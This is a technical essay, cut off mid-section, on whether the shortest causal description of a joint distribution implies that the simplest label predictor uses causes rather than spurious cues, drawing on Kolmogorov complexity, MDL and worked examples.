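# Shortest joint description versus simplest predictor of a label

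## Description length, causal graphs and the two questions about simplicity

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that tries to work out what causes what from data. One principle in the field holds that the shortest description of how a set of variables behave together is one that describes how each variable depends on its direct causes. Machine learning has a similar-sounding idea. The usual methods for training neural networks tend to find simple functions, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats this tendency as a form of data compression. Whether the two ideas together imply that a network trained to predict a label will predict it from the label's causes depends on how one measures simplicity and on what the simple thing describes.

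### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. A sequence of a thousand coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than the sequence itself, but some long strings have a small $K$. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 bits, beginning 1100100100001111110. The match doesn't prove that they conferred, because the bits are the binary digits of π, which a short program can print.

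The conditional version, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it can read $y$. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) describes $y$ as something the program gets "for free". Whether a description has to encode something or is given it as input will matter a great deal later.

$K$ depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most the length of a translator between them, which is fixed whatever the string. Most statements in this area therefore hold only "up to a constant", meaning that two lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits that does not grow with the objects described. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write this as an equals sign with a small plus above it, and they warn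 that the constant becomes negligible only as the data become more complex. For small objects the constant can outweigh everything else, so comparing 12 bits with 15 is meaningful only if we specify the exact code.

No program can compute $K$ for every string, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops). In practice, people use the shortest description within a specified family of codes, an approach called Minimum Description Length (MDL).

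Causal inference needs the complexity of a probability distribution as well as of a string. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that a coin might land heads with a probability that no program can compute, which would give its distribution infinite complexity. Even among computable probabilities, it would be odd to call one coin complex because its bias is a messy number and another simple because its bias happens to be 1/π. They therefore propose describing probabilities only up to a chosen accuracy. Seven bits are enough to specify any coin's bias to within 0.01, which is accurate enough for most purposes. For computable distributions, *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (Budhathoki and Vreeken, 2017) formalizes this by defining $K(P)$ as the length of the shortest program that takes an outcome $x$ and a precision $q$ and returns $P(x)$ with an error of at most $1/q$. The same definition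 applies to a conditional distribution such as $P(Y \mid X)$, where the program also reads a value of $X$.

### Bits per example and the two-part code

A distribution is a rule about what tends to happen. The actual outcomes cost bits too. If a sender and a receiver agree on a distribution, the best code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$, so an outcome with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. The average cost is the entropy,

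$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

A yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is "yes" nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average number of bits still needed to send $Y$ when the receiver already knows $X$. It is zero if $X$ determines $Y$, and equal to $H(Y)$ if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

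Janzing and Schölkopf restate a theorem that, for a string of independent draws from one distribution, the expected Kolmogorov complexity $K$ per symbol approaches the entropy as the string grows. Describing long data therefore takes about as many bits as the entropy of the random part, plus a fixed number of bits for the rule behind it.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, apply this to supervised learning. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With ten equally likely classes and no model, she needs $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per label. This adds up to about 199,000 bits for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To use fewer bits, she needs a model that predicts labels from inputs. Bob needs the same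 model to decode her message, so she sends the model first, then the labels encoded with it.

This is a two-part code. In general its length is $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$, the bits for a model plus the bits for the data given the model. When the data are the labels alone and Bob has the inputs already, the result is what will here be the label code:

$$L(q) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 q(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $q$ is a label predictor, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to the label given some or all of the inputs, and $L(q)$ is the length of its description, ideally $K(q)$. Marty and colleagues average over possible datasets and split the code length of each label into the conditional entropy, which no predictor can avoid, and a penalty for the distance between $q$ and the true conditional distribution. Alice describes the rule once, but the penalty adds length for every example, so a longer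 but more accurate rule can give a shorter total description when $N$ is large enough.

The length of a model's description depends greatly on how the model is written down. Blier and Ollivier consider a network with a million parameters, each stored in the usual 32 bits. Sending it takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the labels of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs) without a model. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to a trained network's complexity, and $K$ is the idealized measure of how short its description could be.

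### Causal graphs and factorizations

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. An arrow from one variable to another represents a direct causal influence, meaning one that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. The variables with arrows into $Y$ are its causal parents.

In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) define causal effect by intervention. $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$ if there are two values of $X$ for which forcing $X$ to take one gives a different distribution of $Y$ than forcing it to take the other. Marx and Vreeken illustrate the asymmetry between cause and effect with altitude and temperature. Lifting a city into the air would make it colder, but turning on the heating in every house would not move the city downhill.

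A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its causal parents. The product of all the variables' mechanisms is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. This way of writing the joint distribution is called the causal factorization.

The graph that will serve as the main example has three variables in a chain, $X \to Y \to S$. $X$ is the input that determines the label $Y$, and $S$ is a cue that the label in turn influences. In causal order the joint distribution is

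$$P(X,Y,S) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)\,P(S \mid Y).$$

Nothing in the probability calculus insists on that order. Starting from the other end gives

$$P(X,Y,S) = P(S)\,P(Y \mid S)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

which is just as exact. (It works because, for someone who knows $Y$, the cue $S$ adds nothing about $X$.)

Suppose a publisher makes picture cards of sixteen animal species, all equally common. A naturalist looks at the animal $X$ on each card and writes the label $Y$, which is "water" for eight of the species and "land" for the rest. A painter then reads the label, without looking at the animal, and adds the background $S$. The painter is meant to paint a pond for "water" and a meadow for "land", but paints the wrong one on one card in ten.

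The three factors in the causal order correspond to the stock of animals, the naturalist and the painter, while those in the reverse order don't correspond to separate parts of the process. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, point out that a change to one mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect changes in the others, while most non-causal conditionals will shift. If the publisher starts printing far more ducks, $P(X)$ changes but the naturalist and the painter work as before. In the reverse order, that single change alters all three factors. The claim about shortest descriptions comes from Janzing and Schölkopf's stronger postulate that the true mechanisms share no information with one another.

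### When a cue is spurious

Someone who guesses the label from the background will be right on nine cards in ten, but repainting the background does not change what the naturalist wrote on the card. A cue like this is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not cause it, and its relation to the label can change in other data.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) emphasise the last of these conditions. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network does well on such photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. The condition matters because a feature can be an effect of the label and still predict it reliably.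 If all painters always followed the same habits, the background would remain a good guide to the label.

The same paper gives a numerical example of the chain above. $X$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $S$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments (sets of conditions under which someone collects data), one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on $S$ gives a coefficient that changes slightly, from about 0.95 in the first environment to 0.98 in the second. But $S$ predicts $Y$ much more accurately. In the first environment, predicting from $X$ leaves an error variance of 10, while predicting from $S$ leaves less than 1, and a regression on both variables puts 10/11 of its weight on $S$. However, Arjovsky and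 colleagues also allow environments in which something outside the system sets $S$ to a million, and there any rule with weight on $S$ makes enormous errors.

So the fault may not show up as poor performance in training. It appears when the relation between cue and label changes, for example when the next painter prefers meadows. Data from a single environment, such as a thousand cards from one painter, may show no sign of it. Arjovsky and colleagues' method looks for predictors that stay optimal across several environments, and as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, it can work only if the spurious correlation varies among them.

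### Two questions

There are now two quite different things that one might want to keep short.

One question is which factorization gives the shortest description of the whole joint distribution. To answer it, we add up the complexities of all the factors in each factorization and compare the totals. For the causal order of the cards, the total is $K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) + K(P(S \mid Y))$.

*Which rule describes the label most briefly when the inputs are given?* To answer this, we compare label predictors by the length of the label code. The animal and the background are both inputs, and a predictor may use either or both.

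Under the first question, Bob has nothing, and Alice must describe the entire run of cards to him. Under the second, he already has the finished cards with the labels cut off. The table lists what she must send in each case, assuming she follows the causal order in the first.

| | Everything | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| How common each species is | Needed | Not needed |
| Which species count as water animals | Needed | Needed only if the rule uses the animal |
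| How the painter chooses backgrounds | Needed | Not needed as such; a rule that uses the background needs the reverse, $P(Y \mid S)$ |
| The animal on each card | 4 bits | Free |
| The label on each card | 0 bits, since the animal settles it | 0 bits from the animal, 0.47 from the background alone |
| The background on each card | 0.47 bits | Free |

Describing everything takes 4.47 bits a card, on top of the description of the distribution itself. The reverse order also takes 4.47 bits: 1 for the background, 0.47 for the label given the background, and 3 for which of eight species it is. Marx and Vreeken prove for two variables that the expected total is the complexity of the factors plus the entropy of the joint distribution. That entropy is the same whichever variable comes first, so the answer to the first question depends only on the length of the factors.

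When Alice describes only the labels, the number of bits she needs per card does depend on the rule she chooses. She needs zero bits with a rule based on the animal and 0.47 bits with one based only on the background, and she has to weigh that difference against the length of each rule. She no longer has to describe the frequencies of the species, which she previously had to describe in full.

The two questions look alike largely because both involve $P(Y \mid X)$, the naturalist's rule. In the first question, the rule's length is added to the lengths of $P(X)$ and $P(S \mid Y)$. In the second, the rule is compared on its own with every other rule Alice could send, including "pond means water".

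## Why the causal factorization is held to be the shortest description of the joint distribution

For describing a whole joint distribution, the standard advice in this field is to describe the mechanisms one at a time. Lemeire and Dirkx stated the idea first, and Janzing and Schölkopf turned it into a test for causal graphs. They accept a graph over the variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ only if

$$K(P(X_1,\dots,X_n)) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_j K(P(X_j \mid PA_j)).$$

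Here $PA_j$ stands for the causal parents of $X_j$, and the small plus means equality up to a constant. This postulate is usually called the algorithmic independence of conditionals.

Half of the equation is trivially true. Anyone who has all the factors can multiply them together, so the shortest description of the joint distribution is never more than a constant longer than the descriptions of the factors laid end to end. What the postulate adds is that nobody can do better than this by spotting something that two mechanisms have in common and describing it only once. For two objects $s$ and $t$, the number of bits one could save in that way is their algorithmic mutual information,

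$$I(s:t) \stackrel{+}{=} K(s) + K(t) - K(s,t).$$

For a single arrow $X \to Y$, the postulate therefore amounts to $I(P(X):P(Y \mid X)) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$.

The comparison between factorizations follows in one step. The factors in the reverse order also suffice to compute the joint distribution, so their total can't be lower than $K(P(X,Y))$, and according to the postulate the causal total equals $K(P(X,Y))$. Hence

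$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) \stackrel{+}{\le} K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)).$$

The claim is that no other order gives a description shorter than the causal one by more than a constant, so another order may be just as short. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) states the rule in this weak form. Budhathoki and Vreeken want a method that returns an answer, so they pick whichever direction has the lower total description length.

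*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (Janzing and Steudel, 2009) reports that Lemeire and Dirkx mainly wanted instead to justify faithfulness, an older assumption that the only independences in the data are those that the graph forces. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through the kidneys. The drug and blood pressure would look unrelated only because the two mechanisms happened to cancel, and we could then infer the strength of one from that of the other.

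*Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals* (Lemeire and Janzing, 2013) argues that the postulate is a better assumption than faithfulness, which sometimes leads people to reject a graph just because one mechanism is simple, for instance deterministic. The picture cards would violate faithfulness for this reason. Once the animal is known, the label adds no information about the background, but the chain from animal to label to background doesn't imply that independence. The postulate allows simple mechanisms because it restricts only what the mechanisms have in common.

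### The source and the machine

Janzing and Schölkopf argue for the postulate by modeling $X \to Y$ as two devices. A source emits values of $X$ with frequencies $P(X)$. A machine takes each value and returns a value of $Y$ according to $P(Y \mid X)$. In the card example, the publisher's stock of animals is the source and the naturalist is the machine.

The argument assumes that $P(X)$ is a property of the source and $P(Y \mid X)$ a property of the machine, and that neither depends on which value is passing between them. Another premise, which Janzing and Steudel call the causal principle, is that if describing two objects together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately, then one influenced the other or something else influenced both. Their example is a pair of T-shirts from different companies with the same sophisticated pattern, which nobody would believe two designers came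 up with independently.

The remaining premise is that the source and the machine are ordinarily designed independently, even though values of $X$ pass from one to the other. The publisher chose print runs without asking how the naturalist sorts animals, and the naturalist sorts them the same way whatever the print runs are. If so, $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ share no information, and the shortest description of the joint distribution describes each separately. When we don't know the graph, we can reverse the argument and prefer a graph that explains the data without an extra link between the designs.

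The argument depends almost entirely on the premise of separate design. Janzing and Schölkopf adopt the independence of mechanisms as a first principle because deriving it from the causal principle would be circular. As they point out in a footnote, they derived the causal principle from a model in which the mechanisms are already independent.

It doesn't follow from their other main assumption, the algorithmic Markov condition, either. That condition concerns individual strings, and it implies that the complexity of a set of strings is the sum of the complexities of each string given the shortest description of its parents. This equation looks almost the same as the one for distributions, but Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) note in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* that distributions can't simply replace the strings, because a distribution is a function, which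 many different strings can represent. (Schölkopf co-wrote both papers.) Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, make the assumption explicit by drawing the mechanisms themselves as nodes in a larger graph, with no arrows leading into them. The independence comes from drawing the graph that way.

Lemeire and Janzing offer a justification in terms of prior probability. Solomonoff's universal prior gives an object whose shortest description has $K$ bits a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$. Suppose the world drew each mechanism separately from this prior. The average of $2^{I}$ over pairs of mechanisms $p$ and $q$ would then be, up to a constant factor,

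$$\sum_{p,q} 2^{-K(p)}\,2^{-K(q)}\,2^{K(p)+K(q)-K(p,q)} = \sum_{p,q} 2^{-K(p,q)} \le 1.$$

So the probability of two mechanisms sharing ten or more bits would be at most about one in a thousand, give or take the same factor. This is a good reason to treat large overlaps as suspicious, but it isn't evidence that mechanisms are in fact drawn separately, since the calculation assumes that.

### Two bell curves, described in both orders

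Janzing and Schölkopf's main example has a cause $X$ that is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and an effect $Y$ that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred at $\mu + \lambda$ when $X = 1$ and at $\mu - \lambda$ when $X = -1$. With $\mu = 5$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, for instance, the values of $Y$ cluster around 3 and 7.

In the causal order, $P(X)$ is a fair coin and needs no numbers at all. $P(Y \mid X)$ needs $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$.

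In the reverse order we begin with $P(Y)$, the curve with two humps. It needs the same three numbers, for the position of the humps, the distance between them and their width. Then we have to say how likely $X = 1$ is for each value of $Y$. Dividing the joint distribution by $P(Y)$ gives

$$P(X = 1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{\lambda(y-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that crosses one half at $\mu$ and is steeper when $\lambda/\sigma^2$ is larger. It needs two numbers, $\mu$ and $\lambda/\sigma^2$.

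Suppose each number takes 10 bits. We can leave out the bits needed to state that one curve is a bell and another a sigmoid, since that amount doesn't change with the numbers.

| | Causal order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the first variable | $P(X)$: 0 bits | $P(Y)$, from $\mu, \lambda, \sigma$: 30 bits |
| Distribution of the second given the first | $P(Y \mid X)$, from $\mu, \lambda, \sigma$: 30 bits | $P(X \mid Y)$, from $\mu, \lambda/\sigma^2$: 20 bits |
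| Total | 30 bits | 50 bits |

The extra 20 bits encode numbers that a receiver could compute from $P(Y)$. The sigmoid alone is shorter than the causal mechanism, so the causal order is shorter only in total. Counting $\lambda/\sigma^2$ as 10 bits assumes that we want it to about the same accuracy as the other numbers. If $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are arbitrary 10-bit numbers and we want the exact ratio, it can take up to 20 bits, and the total can reach 60.

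If $Y$ causes $X$ here, the distribution of $Y$ has humps at 3 and 7, and a separate mechanism gives the probability that $X = 1$ as a sigmoid that happens to cross one half at exactly 5, with exactly the right steepness. Janzing and Schölkopf consider what the joint distribution would look like if the mechanism were not tuned this way. If the crossing point moves from 5 to 3 and the distribution of $Y$ stays the same, $X$ is 1 for nearly all of the right hump and half of the left one, or about three quarters of the time. The values of $Y$ that go with $X = 1$ then form two humps instead of a single bell curve.

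If the steepness is also arbitrary, this stranger distribution takes five numbers to describe. (Janzing and Schölkopf count six because they list a separate $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid, although only the ratio matters.) $Y \to X$ would be an acceptable graph for it at 50 bits. In the original example, $Y \to X$ is suspicious because 20 of its 50 bits are repetition, which we can see without looking at the causal order.

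The same thing happens well beyond bell curves. Janzing and Steudel study additive noise models, in which $Y = f(X) + E$ and the noise $E$ is independent of $X$. They show that in these models $P(X \mid Y)$, together with a few extra numbers, usually determines $P(Y)$ completely. The tidiest version has $X$ and $Y$ taking the values $0, 1, \dots, m-1$, where $m$ is prime and sums wrap around as on a clock face. If every combination of values has some positive probability and $f$ is not constant, then

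$$I(P(Y):P(X \mid Y)) \stackrel{+}{\ge} K(P(Y)) - 2\log_2 m.$$

For $m = 101$ the deduction is about 13 bits. An arbitrary distribution over 101 values takes hundreds of bits to describe, so $P(X \mid Y)$ repeats nearly all the information in $P(Y)$.

### Why the reverse order tends to repeat itself

A second example from Janzing and Schölkopf shows the asymmetry by counting. Let $X$ be a string of $n$ bits. At each position the source tosses one of two coins, and a string $c$ records which. The machine then flips the bit with one of two probabilities, and a string $d$ records which. Suppose, for example, that the coins give a 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.6, and that the flip probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. Each position then has one of four combinations of coin and flip probability.

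| Chance that the $X$ bit is 1 | Chance of a flip | Chance that the $Y$ bit is 1 | Chance that the $X$ bit was 1, given that the $Y$ bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

$P(X)$ depends only on $c$, and $P(Y \mid X)$ depends only on $d$. But the four values in the third column all differ, so $P(Y)$ determines both strings. $P(X \mid Y)$ also determines both, because the values in the last column all differ too. If $c$ and $d$ are random strings of 100 bits each, the causal order takes 200 bits and the reverse order takes 400, because the reverse order encodes both strings twice. If the two coins are identical, nothing depends on $c$, and the totals fall to 100 and 200. The totals are the same if the coins differ but the machine has only one way of treating a bit, because then nothing depends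 on $d$. If there is only one coin and only one treatment, nothing depends on either string, and the two orders take the same number of bits.

More generally, $N$ possible sources and $M$ possible machines can produce up to $N \cdot M$ different distributions $P(Y)$ and up to $N \cdot M$ different conditionals $P(X \mid Y)$. With 1,024 sources and 1,024 machines, picking the source takes 10 bits and picking the machine takes another 10, but picking $P(Y)$ takes up to 20 bits and picking $P(X \mid Y)$ takes up to 20 more.

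Janzing and Schölkopf calculate that the number of samples needed to recover $c$ without error grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so this structure is detectable without an enormous dataset. The argument does require an effect that can have many different distributions. In the example, $Y$ was a string of $n$ bits, and its distribution could carry all the information about the source and the machine, whereas the distribution of a yes-or-no label can carry much less.

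### How much longer the reverse order can be

The factor of two in the string example is the worst case. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that for every joint distribution of two variables

$$K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)) \stackrel{+}{\le} 2\,\bigl[K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X))\bigr].$$

Someone who knows the joint distribution can get $P(Y)$ by adding up its probabilities over $X$, and $P(X \mid Y)$ by dividing the joint distribution by $P(Y)$, so neither takes more bits to describe than the joint distribution itself. The joint distribution takes no more bits than $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ together, so that total is also an upper limit for $P(Y)$ and for $P(X \mid Y)$. For the two bell curves, the limit is 60 bits.

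When $Y$ is a yes-or-no label and $X$ stands for all its causal parents taken together, a small change to the proof gives a much lower ceiling. Keep the bound for the conditional,

$$K(P(X \mid Y)) \stackrel{+}{\le} K(P(X,Y)) \stackrel{+}{\le} K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)),$$

but don't replace $K(P(Y))$ with anything. Adding it to both ends gives

$$K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)) \stackrel{+}{\le} K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) + K(P(Y)).$$

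Describing the label first takes at most $K(P(Y))$ bits more than the causal order, up to an additive constant. For a yes-or-no label, $P(Y)$ is a single number, which usually takes about seven bits. A rare label needs finer accuracy, because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors, but even one part in a million takes only 20 bits. Even if the label's parents were a long medical record whose distribution takes millions of bits to describe, the label-first order would need only those few extra bits.

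In the card example, the causal order and the reverse order give descriptions of the same length. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the sixteen species count as water animals, so the naturalist's list takes about 14 bits. In the causal order, $P(X)$ is uniform and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the list. With the label first, $P(Y)$ is one half for each label and $P(X \mid Y)$ is uniform over the eight species with that label, which requires the same list. Including the background adds seven bits to each order, for a total of 21. The causal order needs those bits for the painter's error rate, which is one in ten, and the complete reverse order needs them for the chance that a card with a pond has the label "water", which is nine in ten.

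Ties also occur with continuous variables. If $X$ is Gaussian and $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus Gaussian noise, we need two numbers to describe $P(X)$ and three to describe $P(Y \mid X)$. The joint distribution has the same form when we swap the variables, so we also need two for $P(Y)$ and three for $P(X \mid Y)$. Janzing and Steudel check that knowing $P(X \mid Y)$ does not shorten the description of $P(Y)$ in this case.

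Tamim (2026), an independent researcher, therefore claims too much in the preprint *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* by writing that "the true causal factorization is always shorter to describe than a non-causal one". Tamim argues that the noise becomes entangled with the signal in the wrong direction. That is a fair account of the two bell curves, but the naturalist's labels have no noise. Tamim trains one neural network to predict $Y$ from $X$ and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, and takes the direction that converges sooner as causal. Tamim reports that this method fails on linear relations with bell-shaped noise.

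### When mechanisms share information

Ties are consistent with the postulate, but an example from Liang and colleagues counts against it. $X$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $Y$ is $X$ plus bell-shaped noise with the same standard deviation. $X$ causes $Y$ by construction, but $\sigma$ appears in both mechanisms. If $\sigma$ takes 10 bits to describe, describing the mechanisms separately takes 20 bits, while describing the joint distribution takes only 10. Under the postulate, we would therefore reject the true graph.

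In the reverse order, $Y$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, and given $Y$, $X$ has mean $Y/2$ and variance $\sigma^2/2$. Since $\sigma$ again occurs twice, the total is again 20 bits. Neither graph satisfies the equation, and their descriptions are equally long. The regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X$ and the noise in $Y$ have the same variance, contains the same pair of mechanisms, so the case isn't contrived.

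Janzing and Schölkopf reply to cases like this by assuming that when the same complex rule turns up in two places, a further causal link explains the similarity. Lemeire and Steenhaut (2010) similarly suggest in *Inference of Graphical Causal Models* that a "meta-mechanism" may lie behind mechanisms whose descriptions compress well together. The reply is convincing when two mechanisms share a pattern of a thousand bits. But with a new node in the graph for whatever fixed $\sigma$, forcing $X$ to a new value still changes $Y$. Someone who used the postulate to decide whether $X$ causes $Y$ would have rejected a correct arrow.

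Sometimes it is right to reject both causal directions between two variables. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a hidden variable that always holds the same random string of $n$ bits, with $X$ and $Y$ as two noisy copies of it. Since the string never varies, $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent. But their distributions are identical, so describing them separately takes $2n$ bits although $n$ bits are enough. Neither $X \to Y$ nor $Y \to X$ satisfies the equation, and neither is true. When no graph over the observed variables satisfies it, they recommend looking for a hidden common cause, selection bias, or a causal loop.

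Shared information can make the non-causal order shorter. Suppose the sixteen species have unequal frequencies, and the publisher uses the naturalist's list to adjust the print runs so that exactly half the cards show water animals. People who assemble a dataset with equal numbers of each class do much the same. In the causal order, $P(X)$ has fifteen free frequencies, since the sixteenth follows from the rest. At seven bits each they take 105 bits, and the list takes 14, for a total of 119. With the label first, $P(Y)$ is a fair coin and takes no bits. $P(X \mid Y)$ needs seven free frequencies for the water animals and seven for the land animals, which take 98 bits, and the list brings the total to 112.

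So the label-first order is seven bits shorter and also satisfies the postulate's equation. Yet putting a different animal on a card would still change the label, and crossing out the label would leave the animal as it was. A defender of the postulate can fairly say that there is now an extra link, from the naturalist's list to the publisher's print runs, but no one could detect that link from the finished cards alone.

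### Counting the data as well

The postulate concerns distributions, and in practice people have only data. Simply putting the observed strings $x$ and $y$ in place of the distributions doesn't work, because

$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^*)$$

holds for any two strings, where $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$. Both directions always come out equally long. Marx and Vreeken restore the difference by having the sender describe each factor of the distribution first, and then the data with the help of that factor:

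$$K_{X \to Y} = K(P_X) + K(x \mid P_X) + K(P_{Y \mid X}) + K(y \mid x, P_{Y \mid X}).$$

On average, the two data terms add up to the entropy of the joint distribution, which is the same in either order, as it was for the cards.

With ideal codes, encoding an example $(x, y)$ takes $-\log_2 P(x) - \log_2 P(y \mid x)$ bits in the causal order and $-\log_2 P(y) - \log_2 P(x \mid y)$ bits in the reverse order. Both equal $-\log_2 P(x,y)$, so every exact factorization encodes each example in the same number of bits, and only the model descriptions can differ in length. The 20-bit gap between the two orders for the bell curves is therefore the same for ten measurements or ten million.

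The causal order is shorter only if the sender describes each factor without using the data already sent. Marx and Vreeken warn against codes that merge the model and the data, and the bell curves show why. Suppose the receiver already has a long list of $y$ values. The receiver can estimate $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ from the positions and widths of the humps, then work out the sigmoid without receiving any more bits. This reduces the reverse order from 50 bits to 30. A long list of $x$ values records only coin tosses and contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so the causal order stays at 30 bits and the difference disappears.

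Liang and colleagues dispute that Marx and Vreeken's total is a version of the postulate. The postulate compares the sum of the factors with $K(P(X,Y))$, which does not appear in the two-part total. They are right that the two can disagree. For the bell curves with a common $\sigma$, the postulate rules out both arrows, while the two-part comparison only gives a tie. When choosing between two orders, however, the entropy cancels, leaving the same inequality between the sums of the factors as before.

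Practical methods move further from the theory by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with MDL. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) lists two concessions in this replacement. Researchers must choose a specific class of models, and they measure the description length of a dataset instead of that of the distribution behind it. The approximation is sound if the class is rich enough to express the true mechanisms and the sample is representative. Janzing and Schölkopf sketched a rule of this kind but doubted that it follows from their theory, because the observed frequencies of $X$ affect the estimates of both $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$.

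A poor choice of model class can easily outweigh the causal order's advantage. If the available models fit the causal direction worse than the reverse by a hundredth of a bit per example, 10,000 examples add 100 bits to the causal total, which is five times the advantage the causal order had for the bell curves.

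## What a shortest joint description leaves open about a single predictor

According to the postulate, no other order can describe the chain $X \to Y \to S$ with a total more than a constant below the causal one, $K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) + K(P(S \mid Y))$. But predicting the label from a single input requires only one conditional distribution. This is either $P(Y \mid X)$, whose complexity is one of the three terms, or $P(Y \mid S)$, whose complexity doesn't appear in the sum. We can't infer from the sum being minimal which of its terms are small, or whether $K(P(Y \mid X))$ is smaller than $K(P(Y \mid S))$.

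The literature contains claims about individual conditionals and claims about the sum of their complexities, and the two are easy to confuse. Janzing (2007), in *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics*, writes that in real data the conditionals for effects given causes seem to be simpler and smoother than those for causes given effects. In the same paper, he also mentions a rule that adds up the complexities of all the conditionals and prefers the order with the smallest sum. Janzing and Schölkopf say that one of their main goals is to justify the belief that conditionals in the causal direction tend to be simpler, but their postulate is about the sum. Marx and Vreeken likewise select a whole factorization. The claim about individual conditionals may well be true of much real data, but the postulate doesn't imply it.

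### Short rules that belong to the longer order

The two bell curves are a counterexample. Predicting the binary cause from its effect takes two numbers, or 20 bits, while describing the mechanism takes three, or 30 bits. Yet the full description in the order that contains the 20-bit predictor is longer.

Janzing finds this pattern in an experiment that Stern and Gerlach designed in 1922. A furnace emits a beam of atoms, and an uneven magnetic field pushes each atom up or down depending on which of two values its spin has. The atoms hit a screen in two clusters. Spin causes the height at which an atom lands, because if we remove all the spin-down atoms before they reach the field, one of the clusters disappears. Under simplified assumptions, the heights in each cluster follow a bell curve, so we need two positions and a shared width to predict the height from the spin. To predict the spin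 from the height, we need only the midpoint and steepness of a sigmoid.

The same sigmoid can also be a causal mechanism. When a continuous variable influences a binary one, the simplest mechanism that Janzing considers is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh(ay + b))$, which again takes two numbers to specify. So we can't tell from the rule's length or shape whether it predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect.

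The difference between the two rules can be larger, as in a random walk that Janzing and Schölkopf analyze. A counter starts at position $z$ and at each step moves one place right with probability $q$, and otherwise one place left. We need $q$ to predict its next position from the present one, but to guess its previous position we need $z$ and not $q$. Suppose the counter started at 0 and stands at 4 after ten steps. It must have moved right seven times and left three times, and every order of those moves is equally likely, so the last move was to the right with probability 7/10, whatever $q$ is.

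If $z$ takes 3 bits and $q$ takes 10, describing the walk forwards takes 13 bits. Describing it backwards takes 16 bits: 13 for the distribution of the final position, which depends on both numbers, and 3 to repeat $z$ in the backward rule. But the backward rule on its own is shorter than the forward rule, at 3 bits rather than 10.

In these examples the two rules predict different variables, such as the spin and the height. To answer the question about labels, we need two rules that predict the same variable, one from its cause and one from its effect. The binary variable in the bell-curve example has no cause in the graph, so we can't yet compare its 20-bit predictor with one that uses a cause. Adding a cause gives us the chain again.

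### Turning the cue's mechanism around

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label $y$ for someone who sees only the cue $s$:

$$P(y \mid s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,P(s \mid y')}.$$

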